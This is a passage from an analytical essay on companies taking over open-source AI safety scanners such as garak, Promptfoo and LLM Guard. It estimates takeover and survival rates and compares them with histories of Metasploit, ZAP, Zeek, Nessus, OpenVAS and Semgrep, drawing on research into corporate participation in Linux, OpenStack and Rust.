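The alternative is to include start-ups, because buying the firm behind a tool is one way to take the tool over. Prompt Fuzzer and WhistleBlower then have to be counted along with LLM Guard, and only Meta's PurpleLlama is excluded. At least three of the ten remaining tools (30%) have changed hands, with an interval from about 7% to 65%. The two rules give nearly the same rate, but this is partly luck because the numbers are so small.

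Both numerators are minimums, because a list like this doesn't record sales and its addresses can be out of date. It still listed garak under Derczynski's personal account four months after the move to NVIDIA, and LLM Guard under Laiyer AI's account more than a year after the sale. The old addresses still work, so editors have little reason to update them.

The old addresses suggest that the editors added garak and LLM Guard before the takeovers, so publicity around a deal probably wasn't why those two tools were listed. Rebuff's entry has Protect AI's address, so it was probably added after the purchase.

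The table can't give a survival rate because the status of seven of the 11 tools is unverified. Being on the list isn't evidence that a tool is maintained, since Vigil was still there in March 2025, nearly 14 months after its last recorded change.

A longer list gives a much lower figure. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome AI Security* reproduces a collection that its editor last changed in January 2026. Its sections on attacking language models, guardrails (mostly filters) and scanners have 48 distinct entries. Four of these, garak, Promptfoo, Rebuff and LLM Guard, are documented takeovers. That is 8%, compared with 27% (three of 11) on the shorter list with nothing excluded.

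The longer list has a lower share partly because it includes research code that no company would want to buy and tools that large companies have always owned. But it also includes many obscure tools whose ownership few people follow. If a company quietly took over one of these tools by hiring its author and moving the repository, the 8% would not include that takeover until somebody noticed.

### Other deals

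Several recent purchases resemble these cases, but most aren't takeovers of academic or single-author tools. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy two AI security firms, Dreadnode for a reported $95 million and Fiddler for a reported $400 million. Dreadnode tests models and agents with more than 100 known attack methods before they go into use, and Fiddler monitors agents afterwards.

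Both were established companies selling their own products, so they don't belong in the count. Neither deal had closed when CrowdStrike announced it, and there is no record yet of what has happened since to any free software the two firms publish.

Two other deals are closer to the subject. Snowflake, a data company, bought the firm behind TruLens, an open-source tool for evaluating language-model applications. Snyk bought Invariant Labs, whose MCP-Scan checks the connectors that give AI agents access to other software. The longer list includes MCP-Scan, still under Invariant Labs' name. Both tools appear to have started inside companies. If so, they count under the rule that includes start-ups but not under the strict one.

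### Two survivors out of four

Of the four tools that companies are known to have taken over, garak and Promptfoo are still active, and Rebuff and LLM Guard are archived. Four cases are far too few to estimate a survival rate.

Two of the four taken-over tools stayed active, so the 95% interval for the true survival rate runs from about 7% to 93%, which rules out little. The lower end is the rate at which two or more of four tools would survive only 2.5% of the time. If each tool survives with probability p, the chance of at least two survivors is 6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.07. The upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would survive only 2.5% of the time.

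Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the four outcomes as independent. Protect AI owned both of the tools that failed, and it probably dropped Rebuff partly because it had bought LLM Guard. If we count owners instead of tools, two out of three kept their tool active, and the interval is about 9% to 99%.

The four tools have also had different amounts of time to fail. OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for less than a year. LLM Guard would also have counted as a survivor nine months after Protect AI bought it, but its last release came seven months later. To account for this, Owotogbe and colleagues treat an active tool as having lasted at least this long, not as having succeeded. By that standard, Promptfoo provides little evidence yet that tools survive a takeover.

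The survival rate of these four tools also can't be read as a rate of rescue from abandonment, because none of them had lost its core team when a company took it over. Avelino and colleagues, by contrast, studied only projects that had already lost theirs.

### How fame affects the choice of cases

Buyers announce takeovers and the technology press reports them, but no one announces that a graduate student has stopped answering bug reports. Anyone who counts only the cases they have heard of will therefore overestimate how common takeovers are.

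Counting only the tools a writer has heard of can greatly overstate how often companies take them over. For example, if companies take over 20 of 200 small safety tools, the true rate is 10%. A writer might hear about 16 of those 20, because of the announcements, but only 18 of the other 180. Companies would then have taken over 16 of the 34 tools the writer knows about, or 47%. That is nearly five times the true rate, even though the writer has described each case correctly.

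Fame also distorts the survival rate, though the direction is less clear. garak is well known partly because it is still active, with new releases and conference talks. A scanner that a company bought and never updated could easily disappear without anyone writing about it, which would make takeovers look better than they are. On the other hand, LLM Guard's archiving got attention because the tool had many users and a competitor had a reason to write about it. A company that kept a small tool working for a few hundred users would get no attention.

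Popularity matters even when the facts about each case are complete, because companies prefer tools that already have users, and popular projects may survive more often whoever owns them.

The best remedy is to choose the tools before knowing what happened to them. GitHub keeps old versions of lists like the two above, so a researcher could take the versions from the end of 2023 and follow every entry, including those the editors later removed. For each tool, the researcher would record the original owner, the current owner, the date of any change and the last release. If the true takeover rate is around 30%, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 80 tools. No single list from 2023 is likely to have that many independent tools, but several combined might.

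## Why companies join, dominate and leave open-source projects

The AI safety tools are too young to show how long companies keep paying for upkeep after a takeover, and even a complete count of takeovers wouldn't show this. But companies have been joining and leaving much larger open-source projects for two decades, and researchers can track them because developers often submit code from a work email address.

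### How often companies leave

*Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,322 companies that contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, between 2005 and 2023. In a typical year, about 12% of the companies stopped contributing. At that rate, half of any group of contributing companies would stop within about five and a half years.

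Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack*, also arrived at 12%, for a collection of free programs that run cloud-computing services. Their figure is the share of companies that left between one version and the next, though, and OpenStack had 18 versions in about eight years. With two versions a year, the annual rate is about 23%, nearly twice the kernel's. (Part of the difference may come from the samples, since Qin and colleagues left out companies with less than three months of involvement.)

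Companies most often left OpenStack because they had either achieved their goals or failed to. A developer at one company that left told Zhang, He and Zhou (*Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, 2022) that it had not succeeded in building a public cloud. A company's support should therefore last longest when its goal is ongoing, such as keeping a product running.

Companies that had contributed little from the start, worked less with others or had few employees were more likely to leave the kernel. About 16% of the companies that left were major contributors, ranking in the top fifth of companies by number of code changes. You might expect 20% if rank made no difference. This gap probably understates how much less likely major contributors were to leave, because the ranking includes companies that had left in earlier years, and most of those were minor contributors.

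All these companies were contributing to something that hundreds of others also maintained, so when one company leaves the kernel, the rest carry on. But a small scanner may have nobody left to maintain it if its owner loses interest.

### What each motive predicts

Companies usually have several reasons for getting involved in open-source projects. In the interviews for *Rules of Engagement* (2023), 16 people mentioned visibility and 13 mentioned their business's dependence on open-source software. No study seems to have tested which motives for taking over a small tool lead to lasting upkeep, so the rest of this section is mostly inference from larger projects.

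A company that needs the tool in its own product has the most durable motive to maintain it, because its product suffers if the tool breaks. In OpenStack, companies that sold complete cloud systems tended to contribute heavily to many of the programs, and heavier contributors were more likely to stay. NVIDIA's staffing of garak partly fits this motive. But the company may fix only the parts it uses, and it will probably stop maintaining the tool if it drops the product or writes a replacement for the tool.

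How a company treats an open-source tool depends partly on whether its product uses the tool or competes with it. Companies that sell a paid version of a free program put most of their work into the paid one, according to *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024). This is one possible reason Protect AI's free filters lapsed.

If the company mainly wanted to recruit the author, the tool's future depends on that person. The work may survive a change of strategy if the author can persuade a manager to allow a day a week for it, but it will probably end if the author leaves. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed a maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool, who left his company after a reorganisation. He called the project his "baby" and arranged its transfer to a foundation so that it would survive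 without him.

Reputation gives a company less reason to maintain a tool than to take it over. The company gets most of the credit when it announces the takeover, and hardly anyone notices later bug fixes. Archiving the tool would attract some criticism, so the company has a reason to quietly stop working on it but leave it online.

A company may also want to make its technology the standard in its field. It would then be likely to maintain the tool well while competing with rivals and lose interest once it had won or lost. Meta's PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, may be an example. Maintainers of other projects told Osborne that they thought Meta had given PyTorch to a foundation to defeat TensorFlow, Google's rival framework. A study by Yue and Nagle, which Osborne summarises, found that Meta's contributions fell after the transfer. That decline fits the maintainers'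 explanation, but they were guessing at Meta's motives, and Meta may have just expected other companies to do more of the work.

Of the motives for a takeover, removing a competitor should lead to the least maintenance. The company has what it wanted as soon as it controls the tool, so releases should stop within months, and a later change of strategy could only improve maintenance. It is very hard to establish how common this motive is, since few companies would admit to it in an interview. A lapse in maintenance after the purchase doesn't prove it either, because the company might have bought the tool for a product it later cancelled.

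Users can check some of this themselves. For instance, if the company's other public code depends on the tool, the company probably has a continuing need for it. A press release is much weaker evidence of that need.

### What a salary changes

Linåker and colleagues interviewed ten maintainers, mostly of small projects, and many dreamed of a full-time job maintaining one. A paid job lets maintainers work on the project during the day and provides benefits such as health insurance, which one maintainer said brings stress "way down" compared with self-employment. Donations rarely replace a salary. One maintainer received about a hundred dollars a month and called it pocket money.

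But paying a maintainer doesn't limit how much users ask for. Maintainers said that paid work still spilled into their free time because people expected quick answers. The demands grow as a project becomes popular, and much of the extra work is answering questions and reviewing other people's code. A new feature from a passing contributor can also add work, because the maintainer then has to look after the code. A takeover by a famous company could easily bring in more users than one paid maintainer can support.

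The employer also gains a say in what the maintainer works on. Some interviewees worried that a company would put its own customers' needs ahead of everyone else's. For example, the maintainer of a safety scanner might spend months connecting it to the company's new product while reports of missed attacks go unaddressed.

Paid developers seem to stay with open-source projects. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 112,969 code changes by 4,117 contributors to the programming language Rust. Paid developers were more likely than volunteers to become long-term contributors. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because companies change their plans and reassign people. Among core developers, paid ones also contributed more often than volunteers.

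This is encouraging, though companies may have hired people who were already committed to Rust. Developers who lose a Rust job can also look for another, since hundreds of companies use the language. The developer of a small AI scanner probably can't find a second company willing to pay for the same work.

### Why volunteers may withdraw

Debian, a version of Linux built largely by volunteers, once tried paying two of them. The decision caused an uproar, and some of the other volunteers, who had been doing similar work for free, drastically cut back their contributions.

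Volunteers can also wait longer for a decision on their code. In their Rust study, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which volunteers waited 11 days on average, while employees waited two. Volunteers also had up to 26 times as many rejections. Employees can agree on a change with colleagues before writing it, so some of this gap isn't favoritism. But long waits and rejections may still discourage volunteers from contributing again.

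Of 34 OpenStack developers who answered a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 18 believed that fewer companies take part in a project when one company dominates it. One explained that smaller companies worry about becoming "free labor to the main sponsor".

A project can become more fragile even as it speeds up. In a hypothetical example, a scanner's author makes 20 changes a month and outsiders make 15. A company hires the author and adds an engineer, and together they make 50. Outsiders now wait longer and feel less needed, so they make only five. The monthly total has risen from 35 to 55, but most of the work now depends on one company.

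| | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Core developers' changes per month | 20 | 50 |
| Outsiders' changes per month | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 55 |
| What remains if the core developers stop | 15 | 5 |

Most people would notice that the total rises by more than half. But if the company later withdraws, only five changes a month remain, whereas 15 would have remained if the author had quit before the takeover. The outsiders who left might come back, but they would need time to relearn the code.

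Companies that share control of a project can increase volunteer participation, according to the *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software*. OpenStack, for example, had more volunteers when a greater variety of companies took part. The owner's reputation also matters. Outside contributions to the database MySQL rose after Sun bought it and fell after Oracle bought Sun, partly because contributors regarded Sun as a supporter of open source and Oracle as an outsider.

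A company's presence can itself attract people to a project. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and Rust's original sponsor, laid off many of its Rust developers on 11 August 2020. In *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, Németh and Wachs (2025) studied what happened to Rust afterwards, using records of nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 Rust projects. Weekly code changes immediately fell by 9%, and growth was slower from then on.

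Mozilla's developers made only about 1.1% of the changes to these projects in the first half of 2020, going by their email addresses. Even if all of them had stopped, that would explain only about an eighth of the drop. Former Mozilla staff and their close collaborators resumed or continued work fairly quickly. Those who cut back had no close connection to Mozilla, and fewer newcomers arrived. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's support had signalled that Rust was stable. Other things also changed in 2020, including how much spare time programmers had, so the 9% drop may not all be due to Mozilla.

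Mozilla had supported Rust but left nearly all the projects built with it to other people. A company that takes over a small scanner, by contrast, controls the code that volunteers would be working on. The Rust result suggests that a well-known owner could attract newcomers to such a tool, but that they might leave when the owner does.

### When one company dominates

*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022) found that one company dominated more than 73% of OpenStack's repositories at some point. Qin and colleagues give a test for dominance that compares the two largest contributors. If the largest company made a share *a* of the changes and the second largest made a share *b*, the largest is dominant when

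*a*² > ½ × (1 − (*a*² − *b*²)), or more simply 3*a*² > 1 + *b*².

A company that made 60% of the changes is therefore dominant if the runner-up made 10% (1.08 is greater than 1.01), but not if the runner-up made 40% (1.08 is less than 1.16). If no other company contributed, the threshold is about 58%. Many single-author tools would pass that threshold as soon as a company hired the author. For example, garak's top contributor made about 74% of its recorded changes.

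Dominated projects in OpenStack were less likely to survive. One of them, a networking project called quark, was started by the cloud company Rackspace and went inactive after Rackspace withdrew. But dominance may result from a project's decline as well as cause it. One pattern in the 2022 study, "Last remaining", presumably describes a company still working on a project after the others have lost interest. Such a project would be in trouble whoever dominated it. In the Linux kernel, Qin and colleagues found no significant link between one company's dominance of a part of the code and other companies' decisions to leave.

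Zhang and colleagues suggest that a community should act when one company makes more than half of a project's changes, and should bring in other interested companies if the project is important. This makes sense for OpenStack, which had hundreds of companies to ask. But a small safety tool would cross that threshold immediately, and there might be no other companies to ask.

### Six maintainers and one budget

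A scanner with six paid maintainers looks far safer from abandonment than one with a single volunteer. If each maintainer has a 20% chance of stopping in a given year and the six decide independently, the chance that they all stop that year is 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000.

But all six work for the same company. If it has a 12% chance of ending its support that year (the rate at which companies leave the kernel), the chance of losing all six is at least 12%. That is still lower than the volunteer's 20%, but far higher than one in 16,000. The truck factor is six because it counts people, even though a single company's budget pays for all of them.

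Budget decisions can remove developers in large groups. In autumn 2016, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the cloud company Mirantis laid off roughly 200 OpenStack developers within weeks, according to The Register's *HP Enterprise, Mirantis sack couple of hundred OpenStack engineers* (2016). Developers can also lose their jobs when another company withdraws funding. Intel and Rackspace had set up a joint centre to promote OpenStack, with funding planned through 2018, but Fortune (2017) reported that Intel had pulled out early. Rackspace then planned to cut 45 jobs, though it had already found other work for about a third of the people, according to Light Reading.

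A second employer would greatly reduce the risk of the scanner losing all its company-paid maintainers. If two companies each paid three maintainers and each had a 12% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be about 1.4%. This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic because companies in the same business tend to have bad years together, as the layoffs of 2016 suggest.

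The six do have an advantage over the lone volunteer, because more people know the code. If each had a 15% chance of carrying on unpaid after losing the job, there would be a 62% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.85⁶). Mozilla's former staff show that this can happen. But if the company still owns the repository, anyone who carries on must get its permission or start a fork.

### What a foundation adds

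A foundation that holds a project's repository and name keeps both when a company withdraws its staff. The PyTorch Foundation, for instance, manages PyTorch's website, code repository and social media accounts.

Osborne examined 43 AI projects that companies gave to two foundations within the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. Maintainers of 16 projects answered a questionnaire, and all 16 said attracting new contributors was an important reason for the donation. Open governance was important to 81% of them and influence over industry standards to 63%. The Ludwig maintainer explained that developers at other companies prefer not to contribute to a project that a possible competitor started. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a tool for data projects, also worried and asked what would happen if the team disappeared tomorrow.

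Yue and Nagle found no net rise in activity after PyTorch moved from Meta to a foundation. Contributions from chip makers rose, those from app developers and cloud providers stayed about the same, and Meta's fell. This made PyTorch less dependent on a single company, which is valuable. But PyTorch was already very popular, and several rich companies needed it. If a small scanner lost contributions from the company that employs its main developers, other companies might not replace them.

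Osborne's interviews support this. A maintainer of Elyra, another donated project, said that in every case he had seen, the main inventors still drove the work. A Kedro maintainer had rejected outside contributions because they weren't good enough, and the Ludwig maintainer said that newcomers need mentoring, which takes a company's time and money. If anything, the sample is probably biased in foundations' favor, since an abandoned project is less likely to have a maintainer who answers questionnaires. Osborne was a contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, though the study had independent funding.

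Foundations provide services such as marketing, events and help with licences, which 87% of the maintainers considered important. These services can free up some of a maintainer's time, but they don't include technical work such as retraining a classifier or writing a probe for a new attack. A foundation also doesn't prevent one company from dominating a project. OpenStack has had a foundation since 2012, and single companies still dominated most of its repositories.

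Academics may find it difficult to get a project into a foundation. LF AI & Data, which took 42 of the 43 projects, requires a company donating a project to be a member of the Linux Foundation or have a member's endorsement. A council of representatives from existing projects and the leading member companies then votes on the project. An author who turns to a foundation to avoid depending on a company might therefore need a company's help to join.

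Sharing control among rival companies is also a weaker safeguard for a testing tool than for most software. The PyTorch Foundation's first board had members from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, among others. Such a board would probably stop any one company from biasing a scanner in its own favour, because the rest would object, but it would be less reliable if they all wanted easier tests. A foundation for safety tools would need some board members who don't sell AI, such as universities or large customers, and at least two employers willing to pay the maintainers.

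## What happened to older security tools that companies took over

NVIDIA has controlled garak's repository for two years, and OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for less than a year. Companies have run some older security programs for much longer, and several of these also began as one person's free code. No company has taken over Nmap, the network scanner that Derczynski and colleagues used as their model. Its author, known as Fyodor, was still running it himself in 2005, when a company closed the code of Nessus, another leading free scanner.

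### Paid maintainers for Metasploit and ZAP

Metasploit is a collection of working attacks that security testers use to see if they can break into a system. HD Moore started it as a personal website in about 2003 and ran it in his spare time with a few friends. The security company Rapid7 bought it in October 2009. Moore admitted in Rapid7's announcement, *Metasploit Rising* (2009), that the volunteers couldn't keep up. Almost a year had passed since the last stable release, and hundreds of new features were waiting because nobody had time to test them.

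Rapid7 hired Moore and a developer called Egypt to work on Metasploit full-time, and was recruiting three more people. Moore said in *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* that he could now finish a feature in a business day instead of a weekend. In a thread called *Metasploit Rising* on the project's mailing list, he told users that the main change was help with testing, releases and other "boring" work. Rapid7 kept the permissive BSD licence. According to Help Net Security's *Open source penetration testing framework Metasploit acquired by Rapid7*, it also planned to use Metasploit's technology in its paid scanner, NeXpose. Rapid7 therefore had a continuing need for the tool.

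Metasploit clearly needed help, because it received more contributions than its maintainers could process. But I doubt it would have been abandoned, since a project with that many willing contributors could probably have found new maintainers. Rapid7 has honoured the promise to keep it open and was still publishing the code under a BSD licence in 2025, sixteen years after the sale.

The takeover of ZAP, which looks for security flaws in websites, was closer to a rescue. Simon Bennetts started ZAP, and for years it was a project of OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security. According to ZAP's page on ownership, the team left OWASP in September 2023 because it needed more money to keep maintaining the program.

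ZAP was still short of money in January 2024. Many companies relied on ZAP for their services, but most of them contributed nothing, according to ZAP's January update (2024). A fellowship from the company Crash Override then "saved it from potential closure", according to ZAP's March update (2024), but the team still had to raise more money.

On 24 September 2024, the security company Checkmarx hired all three of ZAP's leaders. According to ZAP's announcement (2024), they would divide their time between ZAP and a Checkmarx product built on it. The licence remained Apache 2.0. The warning about closure came about six months before the hiring, so nobody invented it afterwards to justify the deal. But Crash Override also deserves some credit, since it paid for ZAP when closure was a real possibility.

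In October 2024, the first full month after the hiring, maintainers merged 75 human-written changes, according to ZAP's October update (2024). That shows the project was active, but not that Checkmarx made it more active. The team says it still controls the project, but the program is now called "ZAP by Checkmarx", and the three leaders all depend on one company for their salaries.

### Shared control of Zeek

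Zeek records network activity so that security staff can spot intruders. Vern Paxson wrote the first version, then called Bro, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 1995. The US National Science Foundation began supporting its development in 2003, according to Zeek's *History*. Paxson later co-founded Corelight, which sells security products based on Zeek. Berkeley Lab's *Bro/Zeek Network Security Monitor* describes the company as a spinoff.

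Zeek had long-term public funding and many users before Corelight became involved, so the company didn't rescue it. Corelight hasn't taken full control of the project either. A presentation by Zeek (2025) lists the eight people then on the project's leadership team. Four worked for Corelight, including Paxson, the chair and the technical lead. The other four came from two national laboratories, a research network and the University of Colorado. A ninth seat, for a community representative, was vacant.

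If the team decides by majority vote, neither Corelight's employees nor the other members could have outvoted the other side in March 2025, and whoever took the vacant seat would have had the deciding vote. Outsiders still have more formal influence over Zeek than over garak or Promptfoo. The laboratories and universities involved in Zeek run it on their own networks, so they have a reason to send people to meetings every two weeks. Zeek's BSD licence also lets Corelight build closed products on the code without controlling the project.

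### How Tenable closed Nessus

Nessus checks the computers on a network for known security flaws. Its engine runs thousands of small programs called plugins, each of which tests for a particular flaw, much like garak's probes. *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) reports that Renaud Deraison had been working on Nessus since at least 1998 and started a company around it, Tenable, in 2002. Tenable gained control of a program that had belonged to Deraison, though this isn't a typical takeover because no outside buyer was involved.

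Tenable restricted the Nessus plugins before it closed the engine. It had written most of them and owned the copyright. From December 2004, customers who paid $1,200 a year for each scanner got new plugins immediately, while other registered users waited seven days, as Route Fifty's *New business model for open-source network scanner* (2005) reported. People who didn't register could get only the GPL plugins written by outsiders. Ron Gula, Tenable's president, denied that the company was doing this for money, saying that if it were, "we would just have taken Nessus to closed source".

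On 5 October 2005, Deraison announced that version 3 would be closed. The relicensing worked like this:

1. Tenable needed permission from everyone who owned part of the engine, because the GPL doesn't let one contributor close another's work. This was fairly easy, since only about two people had ever improved the engine, as Deraison told NewsForge in *Nessus 3.0 to abandon GPL licensing*. When a user asked whether he had permission from all the others who had sent in fixes, he answered "Yes".
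2. Tenable applied the new terms to the new version. Nessus 3 cost nothing, but users got a finished program without its source code and weren't allowed to pass it on.
3. Version 2 stayed under the GPL. Tenable couldn't take back rights it had already granted, so anyone could keep using, changing and sharing that version.
4. The plugins stayed under their own licence, which Tenable had already separated from the engine's. People could therefore fork the engine freely, but they couldn't take Tenable's plugins with them.

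Deraison promised that version 2 of Nessus would keep getting regular bug fixes. Fyodor (2005), in *Nessus closes source*, warned Nmap's users not to count on the fixes lasting long. Most people had little reason to stay with version 2, because Deraison measured the new engine as about twice as fast on a local network.

Deraison gave two main reasons for the change. Other companies were selling or renting devices that ran Nessus, and "virtually nobody" outside Tenable had improved the engine in six years. Some users objected that they had contributed by writing plugins instead of working on the engine. One accused Tenable of refusing free plugins when it planned to sell its own. George Theall, who wrote several dozen plugins before joining Tenable, remembered only one or two rejections, in each case because another volunteer had submitted the same plugin first.

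Whoever was right, the plugin authors couldn't stop the relicensing. As outsiders, they had contributed where it was easiest and most useful, and they owned none of the engine. Many projects now also ask contributors to sign an agreement about the rights to their code, and ZAP has required one since January 2024. Depending on its terms, such an agreement can let a project relicense contributors' code without asking them again.

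Tenable has kept Nessus going. Tenable's 2026 release notes list a version from 22 October 2026, more than 20 years after the closure. But people who don't pay have had to accept several changes:

| Date | What changed for people who didn't pay |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | New Tenable plugins came seven days late |
| October 2005 | Tenable announced that the next engine would be closed |
| July 2008 | Companies had to pay for plugins, while home users got them without a delay |
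| November 2025 | The limit fell from 16 scan targets to 5, plugins came 30 days late, and reports and exports stopped |

The change Tenable (2008) announced that May improved the terms for home users and gave qualifying charities the commercial plugins for free. The cuts in Tenable's 2025 release notes made the terms worse. Tenable now recommends the free version for short trials or very small networks, and charges $4,390 a year for the professional version. The 2005 announcement promised only that Nessus 3 would be free of charge, so nobody could have predicted these prices and limits from it. Once the code was closed, users could not keep the old terms for new versions.

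### What the OpenVAS fork had to rebuild

*GPL Nessus Forks* (Fendley, 2005) listed two volunteer forks by 18 October, less than two weeks after Deraison announced the closure. That same month, Tim Brown announced the fork that became OpenVAS, according to Linux Magazine's *Exploring the OpenVAS vulnerability scanner*. Greenbone, which now develops OpenVAS, says there were several forks but only OpenVAS remained active.

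Anyone could copy the old engine in minutes, but replacing Tenable's plugins took years. In 2006 and 2007 the OpenVAS developers did little except clean up what they had. Work sped up in 2008, when two German firms founded Greenbone and companies from India and Canada began writing tests. The developers first had to delete several thousand tests whose licences were unclear or incompatible. Any doubts about who owns the original code also apply to a fork, and people are more likely to raise them once companies sell products based on it.

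By about 2009, more than three years after the split, OpenVAS had more than 13,000 tests, roughly two thirds of the 20,000-plus plugins Tenable had reported in May 2008. The gap probably overstates what users were missing, since some old tests look for flaws that most people fixed long ago. But a scanner also needs new tests every week, so a fork has to keep adding them even after it catches up.

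The work also needed money. Some of the developers had already been building software for Nessus with support from Germany's federal office for information security, and from 2010 Greenbone sold ready-made scanning devices. So a company controlled the surviving fork too. The LLM Guard fork has had a much weaker start than OpenVAS, with apparently one developer and no sign of a retrained classifier.

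### Open code with fewer free tests

Greenbone eventually had the same complaint as Deraison, that other companies were presenting its tests as their own and few of them contributed anything. According to a post on Greenbone's forum, the free collection has received no new tests for large-company systems since 4 September 2017. Greenbone also dropped a 14-day delay on the remaining tests at the same time, so users of ordinary software got those sooner.

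In 2026 the supply of new free tests shrank much further. Dora (2026), in *New VT creation dropped sharply in 2026-01*, counted the tests in the free collection by month of creation and found 1,996 from 2025, or about 166 a month, but only 11 from February to July 2026. According to a reply on Greenbone's forum, the drop was intentional, "but not necessarily permanent", and was meant to draw attention to the paid products.

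The count covers only tests in the scripting language that OpenVAS inherited from Nessus. Notus, a newer part of the free collection, was still getting updates, which mostly helped users of certain Linux systems. But the free collection had stopped getting new tests for Microsoft's regular Windows updates.

Dora pointed out that the collection still looked well maintained, because the status light was green, the program downloaded updates every day, and Greenbone changed thousands of old tests each month. Greenbone's comparison of its free and paid collections also lists Microsoft Office as covered by the free one. A user could easily take a clean report to mean that a Windows computer had no new flaws, when the scanner had hardly any tests for them. The code wasn't the problem, since Greenbone still publishes the program that manages the scans under the AGPL, a copyleft licence.

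The code scanner Semgrep had a similar dispute over its rules, the patterns it uses to find security flaws in programs. Semgrep was corporate from the start, having grown out of a Facebook project, according to InfoQ's *Opengrep Forks Semgrep to Liberate Rulesets After License Change* (2025). Its maker, Semgrep Inc, had used the LGPL, a weaker copyleft licence, according to The Stack's *Semgrep "rug pull" triggers fork storm*. In December 2024 the company renamed the free version and introduced a new licence for the rules.

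Rival security companies launched Opengrep, a fork of Semgrep, on 23 January 2025 (Gooding, 2025, *Opengrep Emerges as Open Source Alternative Amid Semgrep Licensing Controversy*). Aikido, one of those companies, wrote in *Launching Opengrep* that it had joined ten direct competitors. These companies had staff who could start work immediately, whereas Nessus's users waited about three years for companies to organise the writing of new tests. But the backers also had products to protect, and a rival may support a fork only for as long as it needs the code. Critics accused some of the backers of being poor open-source citizens themselves, according to The Stack.

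### How far AI tools resemble these cases

Restrictions on the free version often came years after a company gained control:

| Tool | Company in charge since | First known restriction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nessus | 2002 | December 2004 | 2 to 3 years |
| Semgrep | 2017 | December 2024 | 7 to 8 years |
| OpenVAS | 2008 | By September 2017 (a 14-day delay, start date unknown) | less than 9 years |
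| Metasploit | 2009 | None known | |
| ZAP | 2024 | None known | |

Eight years after Greenbone was founded, the free OpenVAS collection was still getting new tests for large-company systems, but these stopped within another year. garak has been under NVIDIA for two years and Promptfoo under OpenAI for nine months, so their record so far is weak evidence that either will stay as open as it is now. Metasploit shows that a tool doesn't always become less open after a company takes it over.

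Garak and Promptfoo would also be easier to make closed-source than Nessus was. Both have permissive licences, so their owners wouldn't need other contributors' permission, whereas Tenable did.

The difficulty of maintaining a fork of an AI tool is harder to predict. Software makers publish notices about flaws in their products, and Greenbone writes many of its tests from these. People who test language models have no equally complete list of attacks. But a language model can write new attacks by itself, as Promptfoo's remote service does, so a fork with enough money for computing might not need many experts.

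The older cases are least useful for judging neutrality. Tenable doesn't make the operating systems that Nessus tests, and it looks better when its scanner finds more flaws. If Microsoft had bought Nessus in 2005, the scanner's treatment of Windows would be a good precedent for OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo, but none of these five tools has had an owner with a comparable stake in the products it tests.

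In 2009, a comment published by the SANS Internet Storm Center compared Metasploit's sale with five earlier cases. According to the comment, the buyers of the encryption program PGP and the security group L0pht had treated them badly, and Nessus was no longer open source, while the network tools Snort and Wireshark were doing well. The writer seems to have worked for Snort's company, so the praise for Snort isn't neutral. These are also famous tools, and their outcomes may not be typical.

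A well-known tool is probably also more likely to be forked successfully. According to Deraison, 75,000 organisations used Nessus when Tenable closed its source code, yet only one fork lasted. If the owner of a safety scanner with a few hundred users did the same, there might be nobody with both the need and the money to maintain a fork.
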